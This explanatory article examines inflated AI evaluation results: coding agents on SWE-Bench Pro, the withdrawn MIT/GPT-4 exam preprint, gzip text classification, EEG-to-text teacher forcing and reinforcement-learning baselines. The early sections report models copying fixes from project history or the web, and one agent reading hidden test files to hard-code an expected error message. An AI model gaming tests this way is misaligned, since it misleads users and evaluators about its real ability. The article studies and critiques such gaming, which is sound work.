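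Datacurve, a company with a coding benchmark of its own to promote, examined commercial models on SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had each copied the fix from the project history in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed. Runs with copied fixes made up about 18% of the passing runs for Opus 4.7 and 25% for Opus 4.6. The samples were small, with roughly 90 annotated runs per model, so 12% is only about eleven runs. Datacurve found the same behaviour in about 1% of runs by Google's Gemini and in none by OpenAI's GPT models. However, Adams and colleagues link to a run on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, in which GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning website for the solution to a task about a computer game.

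### How many passes depended on looking things up

Cursor's audit is larger and also covers the web. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an auditing agent that read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, run at the highest effort setting. The auditor did not know which runs had passed. It concluded that the model had found the fix on the public web in 57% of the trajectories and in the bundled history in 9%. The model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

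It would be a mistake to subtract that 63% from the score. Cursor also repeated the test in a strict harness, which hid the history until grading and allowed internet access only to a list of package registries. The score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. On 731 tasks, this means:

$$0.871 \times 731 \approx 637 \text{ passes}, \qquad 0.63 \times 637 \approx 401 \text{ retrieved}, \qquad (0.871 - 0.730)\times 731 \approx 103 \text{ lost}$$

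The loss is only about a quarter of the number of retrieved fixes. Apparently the model could have solved most of those tasks by itself but looked up the answer anyway. The estimate could be off in either direction. Losing the web also cuts an agent off from legitimate documentation, which lowers the score. But an agent could still find the fix by downloading a later release of the project from a package registry, if the right registry was on the list. Jain calls the restriction a best-effort control.

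Dan and colleagues at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, also report that an unnamed frontier model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of these tasks but failed the rest, about a third.

*SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a paper by Zheng, Shang and colleagues, offers a third comparison. They blocked code-hosting sites, hid leftover test files and refined 102 tasks. Dan and colleagues cite the paper's finding that, with leakage blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 of its failures became passes. Agents' results vary between runs, so some would change in any repeat of the test, but chance alone would produce roughly equal numbers of changes in both directions. If the model attempted all 731 tasks, the net loss of 171 passes lowered its score by about 23 percentage points.

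These results leave much of the progress on SWE-Bench Pro intact. Even in the strict harness, 73.0% is far above the 23.3% from which the best models started. Comparisons between models suffer more, because the models benefit by such different amounts. Cursor's results for SWE-bench Multilingual include these:

| Model and effort setting | Standard harness | Strict harness | Difference in points |
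|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium | 81.9% | 77.8% | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

Composer 2.5 falls from ninth of 18 configurations in the standard harness to last in the strict one, while Opus 4.6 at its maximum setting rises from fifteenth to eighth. On SWE-Bench Pro, Composer lost 20.7 points, more than any other model in the study. Cursor sells access to Composer, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the loss.

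The increase from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 fits the maintainers' claim that only newer models exploit the history, but it is hard to reconcile with Datacurve's audit, which attributed a quarter of Opus 4.6's passes on SWE-Bench Pro to copying. In Cursor's test, the same model lost less than one point when it could no longer copy. Perhaps it could have solved nearly all the tasks on which it copied without help. Or perhaps it copied much less in Cursor's runs, since Jain notes that how often models copy depends on the prompt, and that they copied more when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Datacurve's small sample may also explain part of the difference.

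Newer models do not always look up answers more often. Dan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 open internet access on the 642 tasks of their revised benchmark, whose images no longer contained the projects' later history. It contacted code-hosting sites in 32 runs, or 5%, and downloaded the task's own project in 25. That is far below the 57% that Cursor found for Opus 4.8, though the prompts and counting methods differed. Without internet access, Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, but this score is not comparable with earlier ones because the revision had repaired or removed many faulty tasks. The fixes are also older than the model, so it may have memorized some of them in training, which no restriction during the test can prevent.

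### Cheating, or a fault in the rules

When issue 465 became widely known, some programmers defended the agents. They argued that a developer who finds a fix in a later version of the software should use it rather than write a new one, as companies that maintain old versions routinely do. Others replied that a developer facing an open bug has no future commits to consult. Each argument is right for the case it describes, but SWE-bench is supposed to represent the second case, in which nobody has fixed the bug yet.

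The instructions generally did not say so. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a bug in jq, a small data-processing tool, and failed because the environment contained a version from after the fix. The agent inferred that the bug was already fixed and looked for the fix, which was reasonable. Another agent obtained the hidden test files and wrote the exact error message the tests checked for into its code. This is much harder to defend, because a user would get a program that passes the tests but may do nothing else correctly.

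To test whether the model had misunderstood the rules or disobeyed them, Adams and colleagues at Poolside added a sentence to the prompt that forbade using online solutions to the specific task and copying from other branches, tags or logs. The model that had made the suspicious jump then cheated less often but did not stop, so unclear rules seem to explain only some of the copying. They give no figures, and they tested a version of the model that was unusually prone to cheating, so the proportions could be quite different elsewhere.

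Loopholes also make comparisons between models unfair. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, points out that they penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely. On SWE-Bench Pro, a model that ignored the project history had to solve every task it passed, and it could rank below a model that copied answers from the history.

Most remedies therefore change the environment, and the people who run these tests disagree about how much to remove. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI now deletes only the history after the problem report and blocks all network access. Cursor and the Center for AI Safety hide the whole history until grading, which is safer but also removes past commits a human developer would consult. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, applies the strictest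 rule. Where `git log` and `git show` could not be disabled, it counts any successful run that used either command as a failure. This rule also fails runs in which the agent used the commands only to find out why an old line of code was written.

The boundary is even less clear on the web. While working on a Terminal-Bench task about rendering an image, one of Poolside's agents found smallpt, a well-known short program that inspired the task but does not solve it. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, because recognising that a new problem resembles a solved one is an important part of software engineering.

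## Three papers whose scores fell when readers opened the code

The agents on SWE-bench had to look for the answers, but in three earlier cases the researchers' own test procedure gave the answers away. The cases are a preprint about university exams, a paper about sorting texts with a compression program, and a line of work on turning brain recordings into text. They date from 2022 to 2024, and the models are long out of date, but the same faults can inflate any model's score.

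### GPT-4 and the MIT exams

On 15 June 2023, Iddo Drori of Boston University and 14 co-authors, several of them professors at MIT, posted the preprint *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023). They had collected 4,550 questions from the problem sets and exams of 30 MIT courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, solved every question in a random test set of 288, which excluded questions with images.

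GPT-4 reached 100% in steps. Each new technique went only to the questions that were still unsolved:

| Technique added | Cumulative score | Approximate number solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with no help | 90% | 259 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 93% | 268 |
| Reasoning step by step | 95% | 274 |
| Criticising its own answer | 97% | 279 |
| Playing the role of different experts | 100% | 288 |

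The program has to check each answer against the official solution to find which questions are still unsolved. GPT-4 also did this check, using the question and the official solution to mark its own answer right or wrong.

Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, three MIT students taking the degree in question, came across the preprint on the morning of 16 June, when it was going viral on Twitter. In *What follows is a critical analysis* (2023), they recall doubting the method within an hour and the dataset within two. Chowdhuri posted their critique the next day.

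The students could raise their first objection, that some questions were unanswerable, without reading the code. *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑* (2023), from the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元), describes their examples. One question was described as a variation on problem 2, but problem 2 was missing. Another required an interactive terminal, which GPT-4 did not have, and a third was a statement that asked nothing. The students counted at least ten questions that nobody could answer from the information given, so an honest score could be no higher than 278 out of 288, or 96.5%. A perfect score meant either that GPT-4 had seen solutions or that the grading was wrong, and the students found evidence of both.

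The solutions came in with the worked examples. For each test question, the program searched the dataset for the three most similar questions and put them into the prompt with their solutions. This is a normal technique, and it is fair as long as the examples differ enough from the question. But the dataset contained near-copies (14 of the 288 test questions were duplicates of others), and a search for similar questions will find a near-copy if there is one. The students wrote a short script to measure the problem:

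$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{length of the longest run of characters shared by question and example}}{\text{length of the shorter of the two}}$$

An overlap of 1 means one text contains all of the other. Many test questions had an example with a very high overlap, and some examples matched the question word for word.

### How a loop with the answer key reaches 100%

The grading loop would have inflated the score even with a clean dataset. In the code that Xinzhiyuan reproduces, the program asked GPT-4 to play three experts in turn. Each expert tried up to three prompts and stopped if the grader accepted an answer. If the grader rejected all three, the expert criticised and revised its answer up to twice. The program could therefore grade up to 15 answers per question, and it counted the question as solved if any of them passed.

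For multiple-choice questions, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model knows a share $s$ of the answers and guesses at random among $m$ options on the rest. After up to $n$ graded attempts, its expected score is

$$s + (1-s)\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n}\right]$$

The bracket approaches 1 as $n$ grows, so the score approaches 100% whatever the model knows. With four options:

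| Graded attempts | Model that knows nothing | Model that knows half the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 58% | 79% |
| 5 | 76% | 88% |
| 10 | 94% | 97% |
| 15 | 98.7% | 99.3% |

About 16% of the test questions, or 46, were multiple choice. If each had four options, a program that picked letters at random would get about 45 right in this loop.

The formula assumes that each guess is independent of the last. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so their scores rise more slowly with each attempt. But one of the revision prompts told GPT-4 that its previous answer was incorrect, and a model that never repeats a rejected option needs at most four attempts to answer a four-option question correctly.

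Open questions have too many possible answers for blind guessing, but the loop lets the model keep trying until the grader mistakenly accepts a wrong one. If the grader accepts 5% of bad answers, the probability that at least one of 15 gets through is $1-0.95^{15}$, or 54%, so even an unanswerable question has a good chance of being marked as solved. In Zhang and colleagues' figures for the full dataset, GPT-4 did worst on multiple choice, at 81%, and scored 91% on open questions. That would be odd for a human student, but lenient grading could explain it, since a grader has little room for leniency when the answer is a single letter. This is only weak evidence, because the two groups contain different questions.

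The students also found an ordinary bug. The function for prompts without examples expected the expert's role first and the question second, but the code passed them in reverse order, so GPT-4 received the question as its role and the expert's name as the question to answer. According to Wccftech (2023), the students thought nobody could grade the confused replies.

Chowdhuri and colleagues reran the test without examples or repeated attempts and had people grade the answers, including volunteers with doctoral-level knowledge. After 96 questions, about 58% of the answers were right, 32% were wrong, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. The preprint had claimed 90% for GPT-4 without help. The 58% is a rough figure because the students had not yet double-checked the grading.

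### Nine days from posting to withdrawal

No peer reviewer had seen the preprint, but some of its authors had noticed faults. On 24 June, Armando Solar-Lezama and two other MIT professors on the author list stated that GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree. They also said that Drori had posted the preprint without the consent of many co-authors and "despite having been told of problems that should be corrected before publication".

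Drori withdrew the preprint the same day. The only reason his note gives is that he had not received permission to release the data or the model trained on it. The note does not mention the duplicates or the grading loop. Solar-Lezama said that Drori had assured him the permissions were in place, according to iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), which summarises a report in the Chronicle of Higher Education.

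David Ha, who later became chief executive of Sakana AI, said at the time that he was shocked that machine-learning experts had promoted a score of 100% without suspicion. He also called it unscientific to keep adjusting prompts until a model does well on a known test, because this indirectly tells the model what to answer.

The students had said that a language model might be able to pass MIT's courses, but that this preprint had failed to show it. Later results are closer to the original claim. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024), a study from the Swiss university EPFL, tested GPT-4 on university courses, and the staff who set the questions graded the open answers. EPFL's announcement (2024) reports up to 85% correct, but the researchers tried several ways of prompting, and success with one of several prompts is weaker evidence than success at the first attempt. More recently,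 MIT itself has concluded that AI can credibly complete most undergraduate assignments, according to Entrepreneur UK's *MIT report says AI can now complete most university assignments*.

### Sorting texts with gzip

In July 2023, a month after the MIT preprint, another surprising result spread on Twitter. Jiang and colleagues had used gzip, an old file-compression program, to sort texts by topic, and reported that it rivalled or beat BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. This paper had passed peer review and appeared in the Findings of ACL, the leading conference on computational linguistics.

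gzip makes a file smaller by replacing repeated strings with short references to where they occurred before. If two texts share many words and phrases, the second adds little to the compressed size of the first. Let $C(x)$ be the compressed length of text $x$, and $C(xy)$ that of the two texts joined together. The method measures distance as

$$\text{distance}(x,y)=\frac{C(xy)-\min(C(x),C(y))}{\max(C(x),C(y))}$$

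The result is close to 0 for identical texts and close to 1 for texts with nothing in common. Suppose one football report compresses to 1,000 bytes and another to 1,200. If the two joined together compress to 1,700 bytes, the distance is (1,700 − 1,000)/1,200, or 0.58. Joining the first report to a weather report that also compresses to 1,200 bytes might give a compressed size of 2,100, for a distance of 0.92.

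The program classifies a new text by finding the $k$ labelled texts nearest to it and taking their most common label. This method, called $k$-nearest neighbours, requires no training. Much of the excitement came from the idea that a few lines of code could compete with a neural network.

Jiang and colleagues used $k=2$. With two voters, every disagreement is a tie, so a fair program needs a rule for choosing one label. Ken Schutte, a programmer who tried to reproduce the result, found that the published code had no such rule. It counted a tie as correct if either label was right. In effect, the code used the answer key to break ties, which amounts to a version of the MIT loop with two attempts.

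Take 100 test texts. For 70 of them both neighbours have the right label, for 20 exactly one does, and for 10 neither does. The published code reports an accuracy of 90%. A program that broke ties at random would get 70 plus half of 20, or 80%. In general:

$$\text{inflation} = \tfrac{1}{2}\times \text{share of texts with exactly one correct neighbour}$$

The inflation is therefore largest on hard datasets, where neighbours often disagree, and almost zero on easy ones. BERT and the other methods in the comparison were scored on only one prediction per text.

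An experienced reader might have been suspicious of $k=2$ from the start. The natural way to break a tie is to trust the nearer neighbour, but then the second neighbour never changes the outcome, so the method is the same as $k=1$. Any apparent gain from the second neighbour must therefore have another cause.

The code made the fault hard to see. Sinai (2023), who reimplemented the program, points out that the original mixed the step that chooses a label with the step that checks it. Software that separates these steps must choose a label before it reads the correct one.

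Schutte had published two posts by 13 August, when Sinai linked to them, so the correction came at most about five weeks after the conference. The second post was about faulty data. A loading problem apparently affected one dataset in particular, a set of Filipino posts about dengue fever.

Jiang denied that the tie rule was a bug. The code computed the maximum accuracy in case of a tie, she replied, and an appendix to the paper said so. If so, the reviewers could have found the rule in the text, although they would also have had to work out what it did to the comparison. She did add results with random tie-breaking and an updated version of the Filipino data. The original paper had claimed that gzip beat every other method on five datasets outside BERT's usual range. Her own summary of the corrected results is much more mixed:

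| Dataset | gzip with all the training data | gzip with a few examples per topic |
|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | Competitive | Best |
| Kirundi news | Poor | Best |
| Filipino dengue posts (updated) | Poor | Best |
| Swahili news | Competitive | Behind multilingual BERT |
| Sogou news (Chinese) | Best | Best |

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka called the original numbers "slightly inflated". That is fair for the method overall but too mild for the Kirundi and Filipino datasets, where the correction reverses the claim.

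The results with few examples held up better, but they are less impressive because the baseline, BERT, was weak. BERT needs more than a handful of examples to adapt to a new task, especially in a language it has hardly seen. It reached only 24.0% on the Kinyarwanda news, 38.6% on Kirundi and 39.6% on Swahili. In a later comparison, a classifier trained on simple word counts reached 46.1%, 59.6% and 63.9%. With all the training data, a distance based on word counts also beat gzip on six of seven datasets, by 1.5 points on average, even with the generous tie rule applied to both methods. So gzip was probably detecting little more than shared vocabulary, which a program can count directly and much faster.

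People still experiment with the idea, using newer compressors. Schutte remains sceptical, on the ground that practical compressors and practical classifiers have different goals.

### Brain recordings and teacher forcing

The third fault lasted much longer. At AAAI 2022, a large AI conference, Wang and Ji presented a system that was supposed to turn brain activity into text with an open vocabulary. People read sentences while electrodes on their scalps measured faint voltages, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). A pretrained language model was then meant to reproduce each sentence from the EEG signal for each word. At NeurIPS 2023, Duan and colleagues presented DeWave, which used the raw signal and didn't require a record of when the reader had looked at each word. Both papers passed peer review.

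A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on the ones before it. In real use, those earlier words are the model's own guesses. With the recording $x$ and guesses $\hat w$, the model picks

$$\hat w_t = \arg\max_w P(w \mid x, \hat w_1, \dots, \hat w_{t-1})$$

Under teacher forcing, the program replaces the earlier guesses with the correct words $w_1, w_2, \dots$ from the reference solution:

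$$\hat w_t = \arg\max_w P(w \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Developers do this routinely in training, because otherwise one early mistake would make the rest of the sentence useless as a lesson. In a test it gives away most of the answer. The following invented example shows what a language model with no brain data at all might guess for the sentence "She was born in New York City":

| Correct words supplied | Model's guess | Correct word |
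|---|---|---|
| (none) | He | She |
| She | was | was |
| She was | a | born |
| She was born | in | in |
| She was born in | London | New |
| She was born in New | York | York |
| She was born in New York | City | City |

The model gets four of the seven words right from its knowledge of English. Without teacher forcing, it would have started with "He was a" and probably never mentioned New York. A reader who sees only the teacher-forced output, "He was a in London York City", could easily mistake it for a blurred version of the person's thoughts.

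In Wang and Ji's case the fault was in the code. A public notice, *Correction on (AAAI 2022) Open Vocabulary EEG-To-Text Decoding and Zero-shot sentiment classification*, quotes the lines that produced the predicted sentences. They pass the correct sentence to the model along with the brain data and then take the predictions from the model's output. The same call is normal in training, so it looks suspicious only to a reader who knows that a model called this way uses the correct sentence as its context. The notice describes the mistake as unintentional but very serious, and also praises Wang's contribution to the field. It does not record whether Wang and Ji agreed.

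DeWave, by contrast, disclosed that it used teacher forcing to stop errors from accumulating, and that it kept the practice in one example for a fair comparison with earlier methods. Both reasons have merit. If one wrong word causes errors in the words after it, a score on whole sentences may hide some ability to recognise single words. And if two systems both receive the correct context, neither has an obvious advantage. But the comparison leaves out the most important baseline, the same language model without a brain signal.

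In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (May 2024), Jo and colleagues trained models on either EEG or random numbers, then tested each on both, with and without teacher forcing. Teacher forcing at least tripled the scores. Without it, the models often began with "He was..." whatever the person had been reading. With or without it, scores were about the same whether the models were trained or tested on EEG or random numbers.

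The noise test is more informative than turning off teacher forcing, which lowers the score but doesn't explain what remains, because a model can match some words just by producing typical sentences. Testing on noise shows what a system scores with no information from the brain, and only the part of the score above that is evidence of decoding. So even a test with teacher forcing could be valid if EEG clearly beat noise. Jo and colleagues' result shows that these models had not learned to use EEG to identify the words a person reads, though EEG could still contain some trace of them.

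By then more than two years had passed since Wang and Ji's paper, and about five months since DeWave's presentation. Anyone could have read the code and the statement in DeWave's paper. The noise test takes no knowledge of neuroscience, since it only requires replacing the input file and training again, but somebody has to suspect that the brain data makes no difference.

Since then, specialists have largely accepted the criticism. *BrainECHO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists reliance on teacher forcing among the main limitations of existing systems, along with language models that dominate the brain signal. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) repeats two recommendations from a follow-up by Jo's team, to compare every result with one obtained from noise of the same dimensions and to have models generate text without being given the correct words.

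*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) notes that some later papers still depended on teacher forcing for their reported gains. It says that without teacher forcing, EEG-to-text models produce nothing that can be meaningfully assessed. The study recorded people reading and then recalling the same texts over eight days, with four repetitions of one set and sixteen of another, presumably because repetition makes a weak signal easier to find.

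Simpler tasks have gone better. Défossez and colleagues used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, and matched three-second recordings to the speech a person was hearing. Their system chooses among existing stretches of speech and cannot write sentences, so nobody can supply it with the earlier words.

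## Reasoning gains that shrank when others reran the baselines

A group of 2025 papers on teaching mathematics to language models overstated the improvement from training because their baselines, the models' scores before training, were too low. Reading the code would not have exposed this, but other researchers noticed because they had tested the same models and got higher scores.

### Training on problems with known answers

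Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding some of its attempts. For mathematics, developers take problems with known answers and let the model write several solutions to each. A program gives a solution a reward $r$ of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common algorithm, GRPO, then compares each solution with the others in its group:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean reward}}{\text{standard deviation of rewards}}$$

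If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO makes the tokens (words or parts of words) in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

The claimed gain is the score after training minus the score before. Suppose that before training, a model can solve 64 of 100 problems but writes 15 of those answers in a form the harness cannot read, so it scores 49%. Training rewards only readable answers, so the model learns the readable form and scores 64%. The paper reports a gain of 15 points, although the model solves no more problems than before.

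### Seven papers with doubtful baselines

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers and published the results as a web post. Most of the papers used Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba releases for anyone to download. The researchers compared the papers' baselines with scores from Qwen's developers and from independent tests. Most of the baselines were too low, so it was unclear how much the training had improved the models. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly.

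*Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), was the most surprising of the seven. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with increasingly useless rewards, down to a coin toss, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose every time. In another paper, researchers trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem and reported that its score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, according to Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the critique.

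The papers' own baselines were 49.4% for the larger model and 36.0% for the smaller one. The last column of the table shows these gains recalculated from baselines of 64.3% and 51.7%, which Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*.

| Model and what the training rewarded | Score after training | Claimed gain | Gain over rerun baseline |
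|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| 7B, the model's own most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| 7B, correct answers to one problem | 75.4% | 26.0 | 11.1 |
| 7B, a particular wrong answer | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| 7B, a coin toss | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| 7B, any answer in the required format | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| 1.5B, correct answers to one problem | 73.6% | 37.6 | 21.9 |

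Against the rerun baselines, about half of the gain from correct rewards remains, along with less than a third of the gain from coin-toss rewards and none of the gain from the format reward. The figure for the smaller model is rough because its rerun baseline varied by several points between runs.

Chandak and colleagues had to guess at the causes from the settings each paper reported. One suspected cause is the answer format, since most harnesses expect the final answer inside a box written with a LaTeX command. A paper that rewarded models for being confident used a different format for one benchmark, and the untrained model often failed to follow it. Baobao Algorithm Notes reports that the untrained model scored higher than the trained one with the usual box. Answer extraction causes similar losses, because a program that compares strings of characters may reject 0.5 when the reference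 solution is 1/2.

Another suspected cause is the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely token. If $p_i$ is the probability of a token at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. At a temperature of 0.1, two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% shift to 98% and 2%. A model that nearly always picks the likeliest token can get stuck repeating itself. Two of the seven papers apparently tested at 0.1 and a third at 0, a setting that the documentation for the third paper's Qwen3 model advises against.

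The prompt template also matters. Chat models are trained with special markers around the user's question, but a base model, which hasn't been trained for conversation, may do worse with them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's official template substantially lowered the scores of its base models. They got their best results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before further training, by using no template and choosing the most likely token at every step, so the template probably mattered more than the temperature for this model.

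The recalculated gains may also be wrong, because they compare a trained model's score from one harness with an untrained model's score from another. If the better harness would also have added 15 points to the trained model's score, the claimed gain would stand. Checking this requires the trained models, which Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release along with the answers to each test question.

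Shao's team responded in June 2025 with *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post that linked to their code and models and acknowledged that different prompts produce different baselines. Their full paper tests the untrained model with five prompts. It scored 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt, 55.8% with a short one that announced a maths problem, and 61.6% and 63.2% with two prompts from other research groups. A passage of Latin placeholder text did best, at 68.8%, only two points below the model trained on coin tosses. (Choosing the best of several prompts on the test itself flatters the baseline, though.)

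The team concluded that its results were robust to the choice of prompt. But models trained with three of these prompts reached similar scores from different baselines of 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2%. The gain therefore varied by up to about 14 points depending on the prompt, which supports the critics' view of the size of the effect.

Prabhu had reason to doubt the 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, having co-supervised *A Sober Look*, which had published a score of 64.3% for the same model. Someone who had never run the model would have had no reason to question the score, because it was plausible and Shao and colleagues had used Qwen's official prompt and the default evaluation settings of a popular training framework. Anyone can download the untrained model, and this kind of check takes fairly little compute. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the model on a single GPU, while each of Shao's training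 runs took about 24 hours on eight GPUs.

### When one question is worth 3.3 points

A baseline can also be too low by chance. Language models choose each token partly at random, and a number called the seed determines those choices. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 20 seeds each and found that scores on small benchmarks varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. One of these benchmarks was AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 questions, so each question is worth about 3.3 points.

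One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, or about one and a half questions. Suppose a researcher tests two identical copies of it once each and calls the second one "trained". The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{4.8^2+4.8^2}\approx 6.8 \text{ points}$$

When two copies of the same model each take a 30-question test once, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about two questions, or 6.7 points. The second copy will lead by at least three questions, or 10 points, in roughly one comparison out of ten. Averaging ten runs of each copy reduces the standard deviation to about 2.1 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests this small.

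Changing the temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers moved them by up to 8 points on AIME 2024, even when the researchers averaged over several seeds. But luck cannot explain the dispute over the 49.4%, because one question on MATH-500 is worth only 0.2 points and the rerun baseline for the 7B model had a standard deviation of 0.5.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under uniform conditions, with ten runs for each AIME test and three for MATH-500. These are some of the averages:

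| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1, trained from it | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| DeepScaleR, trained from it | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting model | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| Oat-Zero-7B, trained from it | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| LIMR, trained from it | 30.7% | 7.8% | 76.5% |

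Open-RS's developers reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, but the rerun found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR's gains held up, including on the newer AIME 2025 exam. Oat-Zero and LIMR clearly beat their starting model on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 but made no real progress on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that reinforcement learning had adapted the models to the older tests.

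### Why a coin toss can raise a score

Even the recalculated gain of 6.5 points from random rewards needs an explanation. Rewards assigned by coin toss penalise good solutions as often as they reward them, so their effects should cancel out. According to Shao and colleagues, clipping keeps them from cancelling completely. Clipping is a safeguard in GRPO that discourages large changes in a token's probability within one round of training. In their experiments, the limits were 20% above and below the old probability.

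With random rewards, clipping pushes a token's probability down if it has risen above the upper limit and up if it has fallen below the lower one. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the limits are 0.024 and 0.016, and training can easily cross either. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the upward push remains, so training reinforces what the model already tends to do.

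When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains, although some runs improved by luck. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a much simpler problem, a repeated choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while a standard algorithm did not.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program and predicted its output without running it in 65% of its answers on MATH-500. Of those answers, 60.9% were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. If the model had used code every time with unchanged accuracy, it would have scored 60.9%. That is 11.5 points above the paper's baseline, or about half of the claimed gain from random rewards. But making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score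 to 64.4% without any training.

Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, either wrote no code or did worse when they wrote it. Random rewards usually left their scores flat or lowered them, so they apparently had no equally useful habit to reinforce.

### Remembered problems or mathematical ability

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's success came from data leakage instead. MATH-500 consists of old problems whose solutions are available online, and Qwen's developers had trained the model on huge amounts of web text. To test whether the model had memorized the problems, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each one. It completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen also completed 6 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems exactly, but none from AIME 2025,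 which appeared after the model.

This is strong evidence that Qwen was trained on the test problems, but it does not show that memorization caused the gain from random rewards. Qwen is also better at mathematics than Llama, and perhaps a strong model benefits from almost any training. If that is the cause, random rewards should also help on problems that the model cannot have seen, whereas a gain caused by memorization should disappear.

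Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions at random. They trained Qwen on 700 of these and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step calculations and once with ten-step ones. Because the answers had many decimals, the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. Performance improved steadily under this reward. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which faded with the longer problems. Reversing the correct reward quickly ruined performance.

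This result fits the memory explanation, but the control problems differ in more than being new. Long arithmetic requires less choice of method than a competition problem, so a habit like writing code may help less. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen often still solved familiar problems after they changed the numbers, which it could not do by recalling a stored answer. AIME 2025 is a closer comparison because it has new problems of the same type as AIME 2024. Random rewards raised the model's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, the rewards that did not use correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. That also suggests leakage, but the evidence from 30 questions is limited, and the newer exam may have been too hard for the model.

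Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen's apparent gain on MATH-500 only brought the model up to the score it had already reached without the chat template. They argue that random rewards helped the model get used to the template and then retrieve answers it had memorised.

Later work has kept the debate open. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination, but argues that the problems the paper used for training were clean. Clean training problems would not rule out a memorised test. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The outcome depended strongly on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and Qwen and Llama showed the same pattern. A meaningless string has no answer to remember, so retrieval of memorised training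 problems cannot explain this effect.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, link the conflicting findings on single examples and inaccurate rewards to how well a model already suits the task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, lists three competing explanations: clipping, contamination, and the strength of the starting model. It cites work that found the clipping effect too small to matter and observed gains in models other than Qwen. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It reports agreement that benchmarks older than the model can make any reward look useful.

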